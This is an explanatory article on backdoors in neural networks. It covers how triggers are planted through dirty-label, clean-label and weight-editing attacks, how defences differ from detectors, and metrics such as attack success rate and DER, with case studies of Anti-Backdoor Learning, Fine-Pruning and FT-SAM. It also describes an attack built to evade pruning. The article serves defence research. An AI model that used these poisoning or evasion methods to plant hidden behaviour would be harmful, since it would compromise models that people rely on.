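# How backdoor defence differs from backdoor detection, in goals and in measures

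## What a backdoor is and where it can be countered

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and can later activate. The network works about as well as one without a backdoor until an input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. It then gives the output the attacker chose. A face recognition system might identify anyone wearing black-rimmed glasses as an administrator. A code-completion tool might suggest an insecure encryption mode in contexts the attacker chose and make sound suggestions elsewhere. Some papers use the term "trojan" instead of "backdoor".

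Researchers usually trace this work to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this the first backdoor poisoning attack, though *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) mentions a forerunner from 2013. *BadNets* was prompted by the worry that, because large networks are expensive to train, many people pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, and whoever does the training decides what the network learns.

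Researchers have since proposed many countermeasures. Some are meant to make a backdoor harmless and others to detect one. What either kind can do depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor and what the defender can access.

### A square in the corner

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, put a backdoor in a network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. To simulate an attack, they stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images, changed the label of all 600 to 7, and trained the network on the full set. The network classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, about the same as a network trained on clean data, but it classified 99.86% of stamped digits as 7.

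Some notation makes this easier to talk about. Write f for the model, so that f(x) is the label it gives to an input x, and write y for the true label of x. The trigger function τ turns an ordinary input into a triggered one: here τ(x) is the image x with the square stamped on it. The attacker's chosen output is the target label t, here 7. A working backdoor of this kind comes down to two conditions, both of which should hold for nearly every x:

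- f(x) = y, so the model behaves normally on clean inputs;
- f(τ(x)) = t, so the trigger overrides whatever else is in the image.

The poisoning rate ρ is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the size of the training set. In the example, ρ is 600/50,000, or 1.2%. (The paper then gives the number of remaining clean images as 44,000, which doesn't add up. If that count is right, ρ is 1.3%.) Papers use different denominators, so their rates can't always be compared directly. Gu and colleagues kept the original images and added stamped copies, so copies amounting to 10% of the original set make up only about 9% of the enlarged one. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) reports the rate as a share of a single class. Its experiments use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, so a rate of "6%" means 300 images, or 0.6% of the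 whole training set.

The network learns the backdoor because the stamped images show all sorts of digits and have only the square and the label 7 in common. Linking the square to the label is the easiest way to fit them. The rest of the training set is correctly labelled, so the network also learns to read digits normally.

Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that reads the digit and one that looks for the trigger, with a final step in which the second can overrule the first. The attacker can't add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, so training has to find weights that let one network do both jobs. The networks they trained matched this picture fairly closely. In their digit network, they found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, they found no such filters, but they found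 groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that fired only when the trigger was present.

The user in their scenario doesn't fully trust the trainer, so she keeps back some images of her own and accepts the model only if it reads enough of them correctly. This check fails because none of her images contains the square. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower.

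Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples and conventional data poisoning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a small amount computed for that input, so that a model that has not been tampered with gets it wrong because of an existing weakness. Conventional data poisoning tampers with training, but it is meant to make the model worse overall, so ordinary testing tends to expose it.

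### Other ways to plant one

Relabelling is the weak point of the recipe, because a stamped picture of a 3 with the label 7 looks wrong to anyone who checks it. Attacks that change labels in this way are called dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but leaves every label correct.

The simplest way to do that, stamping the square only on images that really are 7s, works badly. When Tsipras and colleagues tried the equivalent on CIFAR-10, they had to poison a quarter of the target class before the trigger worked on more than half of the test images, and even then it did so for only one of the ten possible target classes. A network that can already recognise a 7 by its shape is unlikely to learn to rely on the square. So they made the images harder to recognise before stamping them. One method used a generative model to blend an image part of the way towards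 another class, and the other added a perturbation computed to make a separate classifier misclassify the image. A person still sees a correctly labelled picture, but the network now has to rely on the trigger. With the second method, 75 altered images were enough to make the trigger work more than half the time for half of the target classes.

Clean-label attacks are stealthier than dirty-label attacks but generally less effective. Tsipras and colleagues reproduced the dirty-label attack with about 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, and found it very effective. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as generally weaker even at higher poisoning rates. NIST agrees that they typically need more poisoned samples but considers them the more realistic threat, since many attackers can add images to a data set but can't control the labels.

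Attacks also differ in which inputs the trigger works on. The square in the MNIST example turns any digit into a 7, which makes the attack source-agnostic (or class-agnostic). In a source-specific attack, the second condition, f(τ(x)) = t, holds only when the true label y belongs to certain source classes, and the trigger should have no effect on other inputs. The best-known attack in *BadNets* was aimed at a single source class. Gu and colleagues put a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits. The resulting network misclassified over 90% of stop signs with the square on them. It also misclassified, with 95% confidence, a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it. They measured the effect only on stop signs, so the attack is source-specific in purpose, but the experiment doesn't establish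 that the trigger fails on other signs. Gao and colleagues note in their review that most attacks and countermeasures in the literature deal with the source-agnostic case.

The function τ can also blend a faint picture into the whole image or warp the image slightly, instead of stamping something on it. Some attacks train a generator that produces a different trigger for every input. This variety matters because, according to NIST, most existing countermeasures were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

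Finally, an attacker can leave the training data alone and change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do this. Someone can edit a published checkpoint, which is a saved file of weights, and recirculate it. A malicious participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model on private data, can send in a doctored update. Hardware attacks can flip individual bits of the weights in memory, in some versions while the model is in service. Such attacks may leave no trace in the training data, so a defender could inspect every training image and still end up with a backdoored model.

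### What a defender can see and change

A model's life cycle consists of data collection, training, delivery and use. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) groups countermeasures by roughly these stages, and what a defender can do differs greatly between them.

**Data collection.** At this stage the defender can inspect every example and its label, remove examples, correct labels, and choose the model's architecture. Tsipras and colleagues tried a crude check on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were dirty-label poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to compute the loss on each image in the set, which is high when the classifier gives the label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and a person could see that their labels were wrong. Finding 20 is enough to show that somebody has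 tampered with the set, but removing them still leaves about 80, and about 75 were enough to plant a backdoor in the same paper's other experiment. Human inspection loses most of its value against clean-label poison, because the labels look right.

Some defenders never see the data. In federated learning, for example, the server receives updates from the participants but has no access to their examples.

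**Training.** A defender who runs the training can see everything just mentioned and watch how the model changes as it learns. She can change the training objective, the optimisation algorithm, or the whole procedure. This is the most powerful position on the list, but it doesn't make the poison obvious. When Tsipras and colleagues tracked their clean-label poisoned images through training, the loss on them was similar to the loss on clean images, and often much lower, because the model had learned to use the trigger to classify them correctly.

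At delivery, the defender has a finished model of doubtful origin and perhaps a few clean examples. She usually has no access to the training data, and she doesn't know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. If she has the weights, she can still run any input through the model, examine the activity of its neurons, remove some of them, retrain the model, or refuse to use it. If the supplier only lets her send inputs and read outputs, she loses most of these options.

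In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on countermeasures and found that nearly 60% act after training, against 33% during it. They argue that this neglects the earlier stages, where countermeasures can be more effective. This criticism seems fair for organisations that train their own models, but someone who downloads a trained model cannot intervene at those stages.

**Use.** Once the model is in service, inputs arrive one after another, and a defender may control only those inputs. She can reject a suspicious one or try to clean it before the model sees it, but she has to act quickly. Unlike the recipient of a finished model, she can see the trigger itself if an attacker uses it. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that a countermeasure at this stage may even identify who is trying to exploit the backdoor. Attacks on a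 running model's memory also have to be countered at this stage, since inspection before deployment can't find a change made afterwards.

Countermeasures for different stages start from such different information that comparing them directly makes little sense, as the same paper notes. A defender can use several together.

### The clean held-out set

Nearly all of this work assumes that the defender has a clean held-out set, a small number of correctly labelled examples that she trusts and that were not used in training. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature. She might get the set from a trusted source or by inspecting examples one by one, which is slow and keeps the set small. Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to trustworthy data among the practical constraints on any countermeasure.

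The set normally contains no triggered inputs. In *STRIP*, for instance, Gao and colleagues assume that the defender has a small validation set but no stamped images, because an attacker is very unlikely to hand over the poisoned data along with the model. Testing the model's accuracy on the set therefore can't expose a backdoor, as *BadNets* shows. But the defender can use the set to train an independent classifier to look for implausible labels, as in the experiment with 1,024 images, or to establish a baseline of normal behaviour against which to judge a suspicious input.

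A defender can also train a poisoned model further. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data can greatly weaken the backdoor across a range of models, even when the defender knows nothing about the poisoning method. In an older experiment, however, the backdoor still had an effect after retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network retrained from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The retraining had replaced only the final layers, and the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the earlier layers.

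## Making a backdoor harmless versus finding out whether it is there

Retraining a suspect network on clean images is a defence against backdoors. It may weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't reveal whether there was one. Checking the training images with the highest loss is a detection method. It can reveal tampering, but any poisoned images stay in the training data until someone acts on the result.

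### What each one returns

A defence returns something to use, usually a model and sometimes a single prediction. Take the model f, the trigger function τ and the target label t from the MNIST example, and write f′ for the model after treatment. The defender wants two conditions to hold for nearly every input x:

- f′(x) = y, so the model is still useful;
- f′(τ(x)) ≠ t, so the trigger no longer produces the attacker's output (leaving aside inputs that really belong to class t).

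*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) sets much the same pair of goals for language models. The condition on triggered inputs is fairly weak, since a network that reads a stamped 3 as a 5 satisfies it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, also require the correct label to be recovered, so that a stamped 3 reads as a 3 again. *BackFlush* (2026) also requires the repaired model to keep any watermark, a hidden response that some owners build into a model so they can later prove it is theirs. This can be awkward because, as Gao and colleagues mention, some watermarks are themselves backdoors.

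A detector reports whether a model is backdoored and leaves the model unchanged. In *BackFlush*, the detector is a function that takes the suspect model, a clean baseline model and some probe data, and returns 1 for "backdoored" and 0 otherwise. *IU* (2026), which presents a new attack, also distinguishes removal, which cleanses the model, from detection, which only establishes whether there is a backdoor.

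A defence can be useful even if it treats every model alike, but a detector has to distinguish models with a backdoor from those without one. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) point out in *CBD* that a detector that always reports a backdoor would catch every attack but be useless in practice.

### What a detector can judge

Detectors judge training samples, whole models or live inputs, and each kind of verdict permits a different action.

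| Object | When | What the defender can do if it looks bad | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | Before or during training | Discard or correct it | Any poison the detector missed |
| Model | Usually before deployment | Refuse to use it | The need for a model |
| Live input | In service | Refuse to act on it | The backdoor in the model |

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) describes denying the use of a malicious object as the usual response to detecting one. Abad and colleagues mention a less drastic option for training samples, which is to remove the trigger and keep the rest of the sample.

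Gao and colleagues argue that if their detector flags a live input, the model itself is very likely backdoored, because a clean model would not respond to the trigger. But an operator whose detector has passed a million inputs can't conclude that the model is clean, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

### Who needs which

A buyer choosing among several models mostly needs to know whether each one has a backdoor, because she can turn down a suspicious model and take another. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar user, who has an app or an old system containing a neural network and wants to know whether the network has a backdoor. They assume that she has no clean model of comparable accuracy for the same task, since otherwise she could use that model and skip the detection. The detector in *BackFlush* needs a clean baseline model, so it only makes sense for a buyer if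 the baseline is worse than the suspect model in some way she cares about.

An operator who has to keep a service running may need more than detection. Li, Zhu and colleagues, writing about customers who send their images to a model on someone else's servers, complain that detectors "simply discard suspicious models or samples". Discarding the input leaves the customer without an answer, and she loses the service if she discards the model. She needs a defence that works on her inputs, because she can't change the weights. An operator who holds the weights can also prune or retrain the model. Refusing the input is sometimes enough, as when a face recognition system at a door can ask the visitor to take off the black-rimmed glasses and try again.

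Operators could apply a defence to every model and skip detection. Gao and colleagues object that this is cumbersome, because most deployed models are clean, and that one well-known removal method greatly reduces accuracy. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) applied three existing defences to CIFAR-10 networks with no backdoor, and accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 4 percentage points. The largest drop is partly due to the set-up, because for that method they kept removing neurons until the network's accuracy fell below that of the other defences. An operator with good reason to distrust her supplier may accept a loss of one point, but it's harder to justify for every model in service.

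An investigator who wants to know who planted a backdoor needs more than confirmation that it exists. Abbasi and colleagues list localisation as a separate goal alongside detection and repair. It means estimating what the trigger looks like or which part of the input it occupies. Flagged training samples may be her best lead, because there may be a record of who supplied them. A flagged live input may lead to the person who presented it. Defences such as pruning or retraining can hinder her because they alter the weights that hold the evidence, so she should keep an untouched copy of the model.

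### The two senses of "defence"

The literature uses "defence" for both goals. Gao and colleagues call STRIP "a defence against trojan attacks" in their title, but it only detects suspicious inputs and does not change the model. It blends an incoming image with other images and flags the incoming image if the model's prediction stays suspiciously constant. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) sorts defences into five kinds, and three of them are detection: of poisoned training samples, of poisoned test samples and of attacked models. Xiang and colleagues also treat detection as a task within defence, with repair as a later step. Li and colleagues call both "defence" too, but they stress that the model still needs purifying after detection.

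If STRIP flags a stamped digit and the system refuses to act on it, the attacker doesn't get the 7 he wanted, so a security engineer could reasonably call the combination of detector and refusal a defence. But this broad usage applies the same word to systems whose model is still backdoored and systems whose model is not. If someone switches STRIP off, or it misses an input, the trigger still works. The broad usage also groups together methods that need different measures. Abad and colleagues note that the metrics in a paper depend on whether it deals with detection or removal, and they list the lack of standard terminology among the field's open problems.

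From here on, "defence" means only an intervention meant to stop the backdoor behaviour while keeping the model useful. "Countermeasure" covers both defences and detectors.

In their own taxonomy, Abad and colleagues divide countermeasures into three tasks:

- **Malicious sample detection** looks for poisoned samples in the training set.
- **Backdoor detection** looks for the backdoor itself, during training or afterwards.
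- **Backdoor removal** takes the backdoor out of a trained model "after the backdoor is detected".

This is close to the distinction between verdicts and repairs, but it has two problems. First, it doesn't clearly cover live inputs, because its definition of sample detection mentions only the training set. This omission is strange because STRIP, which checks live inputs, is the second most common baseline in the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed. Second, the word "after" puts detection before removal, which is sensible, but many removal methods don't follow that order. Neural Attention Distillation, which they include in their own experiments, fine-tunes the model on clean data and then uses the result as a teacher for a second round of fine-tuning, without ever checking whether there is a backdoor.

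### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Some methods include a detection step but still return a model. The best known is probably Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues designed to train a clean model on poisoned data.

ABL relies on the fact that networks learn a backdoor faster than they learn the real task. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. Every time, the average loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Simply picking out the low-loss images doesn't work well, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and, later in training, many clean images reach a low one. So ABL first widens the gap. For an example with loss ℓ, it minimises

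sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold, set to 0.5 in most of the experiments. While ℓ is above γ, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once ℓ drops below γ, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss on clean images from settling at a low value, but the network learns the poisoned images so quickly that they slip through. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

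By then the network has already learned the backdoor. ABL trains on the full set for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy and then spends 20 epochs on unlearning. The objective for this last stage is

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

Raising the loss on the isolated images breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. Against the attack from *BadNets*, this reduced the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, from 100% to 3.04%. Accuracy on clean images was 86.11%, compared with 85.43% for the untreated network.

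The isolation step in effect detects poisoned training samples. In this experiment, all 500 images it picked were poisoned, compared with only 26% without the threshold. Yet when Li and colleagues discarded those 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, because about 4,500 poisoned images were still in the set. Discarding 20% of the data cut the rate to 11.21%, but only a tenth of the data was poisoned, so at least half of the discarded images were clean. Unlearning can work with so few examples because the poisoned images ABL misses carry the same trigger as the ones it catches. It still worked against this attack when Li and colleagues poisoned 70% of the training set, though at that level two of the other attacks kept success rates above 60%.

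ABL is a defence because it returns a model that should no longer respond to the trigger. It can't serve as a detector of poisoned data sets, because it isolates 1% of the images whether or not the set is poisoned. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it unlearned 500 clean images, which reduced accuracy only slightly, to 88.41% from 89.12% with ordinary training.

The fixed share is more of a problem when few images are poisoned. In the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran ABL with five random seeds. They found that its results against some attacks varied widely at low poisoning rates because the isolation step had become unreliable. At 0.1%, the lowest rate they tested, only 50 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, so at least 450 of the 500 that ABL isolates must be clean.

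### Purifiers, and alarms that trigger a repair

A purifier cleans every input before it reaches the model, but doesn't report whether any input contains a trigger. BDFirewall, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, first cuts out conspicuous patches and fills in the gaps. It then removes faint patterns that cover the whole image. Finally, it adds a little noise to disrupt subtler triggers and restores the picture with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. This involves some detection, since the system has to find a patch before it can cut it out. But BDFirewall is a defence because it gives the user a prediction that should no longer depend on the trigger. The model still contains the backdoor, and any trigger that gets past the purifier will activate it.

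*ODPure* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that locate objects in pictures. The defender doesn't know whether a trigger exists, and aims to keep the attack success rate low while preserving the network's usefulness. Neither goal involves reporting an attack, so an operator who relies on a purifier alone could be under attack for months without knowing it.

Other systems run detection first and then act on the result. According to *MM-BD* (2022), some detectors of live inputs also try to correct the model's decision on the inputs they flag. *BackFlush* applies detection to the whole model and defines its repair function only for the case where the detector returns 1, meaning it has flagged a backdoor. Otherwise, the user gets the original model back.

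Neural Cleanse, an older method, works similarly. It searches for a possible trigger, flags the model if it finds a suspiciously small one, and then uses that trigger to repair the model. This explains why *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) classifies it as mitigation while Li and colleagues classify it as detection. Because it is a detector followed by a defence, a fair evaluation has to assess both parts. When Wu and colleagues ran it with five random seeds, the attack success rate fell sharply in the runs where it flagged the model and stayed high in the others. An average over such runs describes neither outcome, and a poor average doesn't show that the repair is bad, because it may come from missed detections.

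The repair may also need the detector to identify the trigger, not just report whether there is a backdoor. Li and colleagues combined their unlearning step with Neural Cleanse for a defender who has a finished model and 500 clean images. They used the triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse in place of isolated training samples. The attack success rate of the *BadNets* attack fell from 100% to 0.12% with almost no loss of accuracy, but against two of the other three attacks accuracy dropped by two to four points. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), on language models, assumes that the defender already knows both the trigger and the rule for inserting it. Its method can't be used on a model that a detector has only flagged, and how well it works depends on how accurately someone else has identified the trigger.

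## Attack success rate and benign accuracy

A defence has to stop the trigger from working and leave the model useful, and researchers usually measure each goal with one number. Both numbers come from a test set of n labelled images, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), that played no part in training. Benign accuracy is the share of them that the model labels correctly:

benign accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

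For the attack success rate (ASR), the researcher adds the trigger to the test images and counts how often the model gives the attacker's label. She normally leaves out the images that really belong to the target class t:

ASR = (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t and f(τ(xᵢ)) = t) / (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t)

Someone who suspects a model has a backdoor can measure its benign accuracy on clean held-out data, but not its attack success rate (ASR), because they don't know the trigger or the target label. Researchers can measure ASR in experiments because they plant the backdoor themselves. After applying a defence, they check whether their trigger still works.

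A defence can easily do well on attack success rate or benign accuracy alone. Doing nothing to the backdoored MNIST network from *STRIP* preserves its accuracy but leaves the backdoor intact. Replacing the network with a program that labels every image a 3 reduces the attack success rate to 0, because the attacker's target is 7, but the program classifies only about a tenth of ordinary digits correctly.

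The formula for ASR has to fit the attack. If the trigger is meant to work only on stop signs, the count should include only stop signs, since including other signs would make a working backdoor look weak. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target (a stamped 3 becomes a 4, a stamped 4 becomes a 5), so there is no single target class to leave out. For untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines ASR as 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs) / (accuracy on clean inputs). A network that ignores the trigger scores about 0, and one that gets every triggered input wrong scores 1.

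### Images that already belong to the target class

Suppose a network has no backdoor and labels 92% of images correctly, with or without the trigger. The test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes. Of the 1,000 images in the target class, the network correctly gives 920 the target label. It mislabels 720 of the other 9,000, and if its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 80 of those images get the target label.

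- With the target class included, ASR is (920 + 80) / 10,000, or 10%.
- With the target class left out, ASR is 80 / 9,000, or about 0.9%.

The first figure looks like a backdoor that works one time in ten, although the network has no backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) leaves these images out to keep comparisons fair. The second figure is a useful reference point. If a defence lowers ASR to 1% on a task like this, the trigger works no better than it would on an untampered network, so a rival defence that reaches 0.2% hasn't necessarily removed more of the backdoor.

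The distortion shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 200 classes of equal size, the target class makes up 0.5% of the test set, so including it adds at most half a percentage point.

### Robust accuracy

A low ASR only means that the model has stopped giving the attacker's answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, an extended version of their 2022 benchmark, also measure how often the model gives the right one. They call this robust accuracy:

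robust accuracy = (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t and f(τ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t)

No image can count towards both ASR and robust accuracy, so the two add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images given a label that is neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. For the program that always answers 3, ASR is 0% and robust accuracy is about 11%, since about one in nine of the stamped digits, excluding 7s, is a 3. The other 89% fall into the remainder.

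Wu and colleagues treat the size of this gap as a sign of how well a defence recovers the correct label. They found that the gap was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They suggest that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more classes.

However, part of the gap has nothing to do with backdoors. In the baseline results, a standard network trained on clean data labels only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet test images correctly, so even a perfect defence would leave a gap of around 42 points. Errors on clean images can't explain the whole gap, because the same kind of network does better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 (98.11% against 93.65%), yet the gap was larger on GTSRB. Still, robust accuracy is best compared with the network's own benign accuracy, not with 100%.

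### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Researchers who compare many defences often want a single score. Zhu and colleagues proposed the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

Here ΔASR is how far ASR falls when the defender applies the defence, and ΔACC is how far benign accuracy falls. A defence that takes ASR from 100% to 0% without lowering accuracy has a DER of 1, or 100%. A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 50%, so 55% is a poor result. The always-3 program gets about 55% on the MNIST example because it lowers ASR by almost 100 points and accuracy by about 89.

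Because of the max terms, a defence gets no credit for raising accuracy and no penalty for raising the attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying such increases are rare, but their tables contain several. For example, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 84.49% to 90.47% against one attack.

DER also gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of ASR. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Anti-Backdoor Learning cut the ASR of one attack to 0 but left the network only 48.06% accurate on clean images, for a DER of 80.72%. Fine-tuning against a different attack left a network with 92.59% accuracy and an ASR of 35.50%, for a DER of 81.80%. Hardly anyone would find these two networks equally useful. The operator of a face recognition door would probably reject the first because it makes too many errors on clean images and the second because its trigger still works too often.

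DERs also can't be compared safely across attacks, because the highest possible score depends on how well the attack worked before the defence. If ASR starts at A, the best possible DER is (A + 1) / 2. On Tiny ImageNet, the all-to-all version of the *BadNets* attack started with an ASR of only 27.81%, so the highest possible DER was about 64%. Zhu and colleagues' method reduced that ASR to 2.09% and scored 60.99%. Fine-Pruning scored 77.54% against a stronger attack, which blends a faint picture into the image, even though it left that attack's ASR at 34.40%.

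DER has become popular despite these problems. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports it alongside accuracy and ASR, and Wu and colleagues use it to rank methods. They also define a companion score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses DER to compare a detector with seven defences. A detector's DER depends on its threshold, and the paper uses the threshold that gives the highest DER. A real operator couldn't choose it this way, because calculating DER requires triggered inputs. The detector's average DER was 0.97 when it examined test inputs as a batch. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, its DER fell to 0.70, or 0.63 when it judged inputs one at a time, compared with 0.59 for the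 best rival. Some of the fall may come from a lower ceiling on DER, since attacks tend to start with a lower ASR when so little of the data is poisoned.

### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning shows how a defender can try to lower ASR when she can only measure accuracy. Liu and colleagues started from the finding in *BadNets* that some neurons fire only when the trigger is present. Those neurons are dormant on clean images, so removing dormant neurons should remove the backdoor. The method has four steps:

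1. Run clean held-out inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, and measure accuracy on the held-out inputs after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

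The pruning goes through three rough phases. The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes little. She then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls sharply while accuracy barely changes. Finally, she starts removing neurons that the network needs for its real task, and stops when accuracy falls.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on a face recognition network with a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit network with one triggered by a burst of noise, and a traffic-sign network with an untargeted attack triggered by a Post-it. ASR collapsed after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. A real defender can't see ASR fall, so she can only keep pruning until accuracy suffers and hope that the backdoor neurons went first. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4%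 loss of accuracy, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0 for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

They then designed an attack to beat the pruning. The attacker trains a network on clean data, prunes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the real task and the backdoor have to share the same neurons. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons and adjusts them so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes this network removes these neurons first. On the face network, ASR didn't drop until accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, getting ASR down to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the earlier attack.

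Fine-tuning helps here because the backdoor neurons are now active on clean inputs, so training on clean data changes them. Fine-tuning alone is less reliable against the ordinary attack, because neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs are not updated. The table gives benign accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
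|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

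Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives a drop of 0.4%, which doesn't match its results. The traffic-sign figures look bad because they use the untargeted definition of ASR, which counts any additional mistake on a triggered sign as a success for the attacker. An ASR of 28.8% with 87.3% benign accuracy means the network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with less than 1% before the defence.

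Liu and colleagues scored each result by the defender's utility, which is benign accuracy minus ASR. DER is nearly the same measure. It equals (1 + the gain in utility) / 2 as long as neither accuracy nor ASR rises. For the speech network, Fine-Pruning had a utility of 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning alone had 0.555 and 0.468. Fine-Pruning was therefore the better choice against both attacks. Liu and colleagues also say that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This fits the results for the traffic-sign network but not those for the speech network, where fine-tuning did worse against the pruning-aware attack.

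Fine-Pruning did less well in later tests. Zhu and colleagues ran it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Average accuracy was 92.14%, the highest of the nine methods they compared, and average ASR fell from 95.71% to 21.72%. But ASR after the defence ranged from 0.66% against an attack that warps the image slightly to 78.72% against a clean-label attack, so an operator who doesn't know which attack she faces can't rely on the average.

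Zhu and colleagues also tested pruning without fine-tuning against eight attacks. It lowered accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 97% for seven of the eight. In 2018, by contrast, pruning alone had disabled the backdoor in a face recognition network. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier findings that the effect of pruning depends heavily on the network's structure. Combining pruning with fine-tuning still reduced ASR much more than either step alone. Against the blended-picture attack, ASR was 99.31% after pruning, 82.22% after fine-tuning, and 8.32% after both.

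Zhu and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuning fails because a backdoored network already fits clean images well, so further training on them barely changes its weights. They observed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have unusually large weights. Their defence, FT-SAM, looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the network's loss on clean images, then trains the network to do well even after that change. Larger weights are allowed to change more, so the backdoor neurons are affected most. Raising ρ, the parameter that limits the size of the change, removes the backdoor more thoroughly, though a lower value protects accuracy when clean data is scarce.

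FT-SAM reduced average ASR to 2.47% on CIFAR-10, with 92.10% accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, but accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%. These are good results, though the method's designers reported them. A defender using FT-SAM also has to choose ρ without being able to measure ASR, just as a defender who prunes has to decide when to stop.

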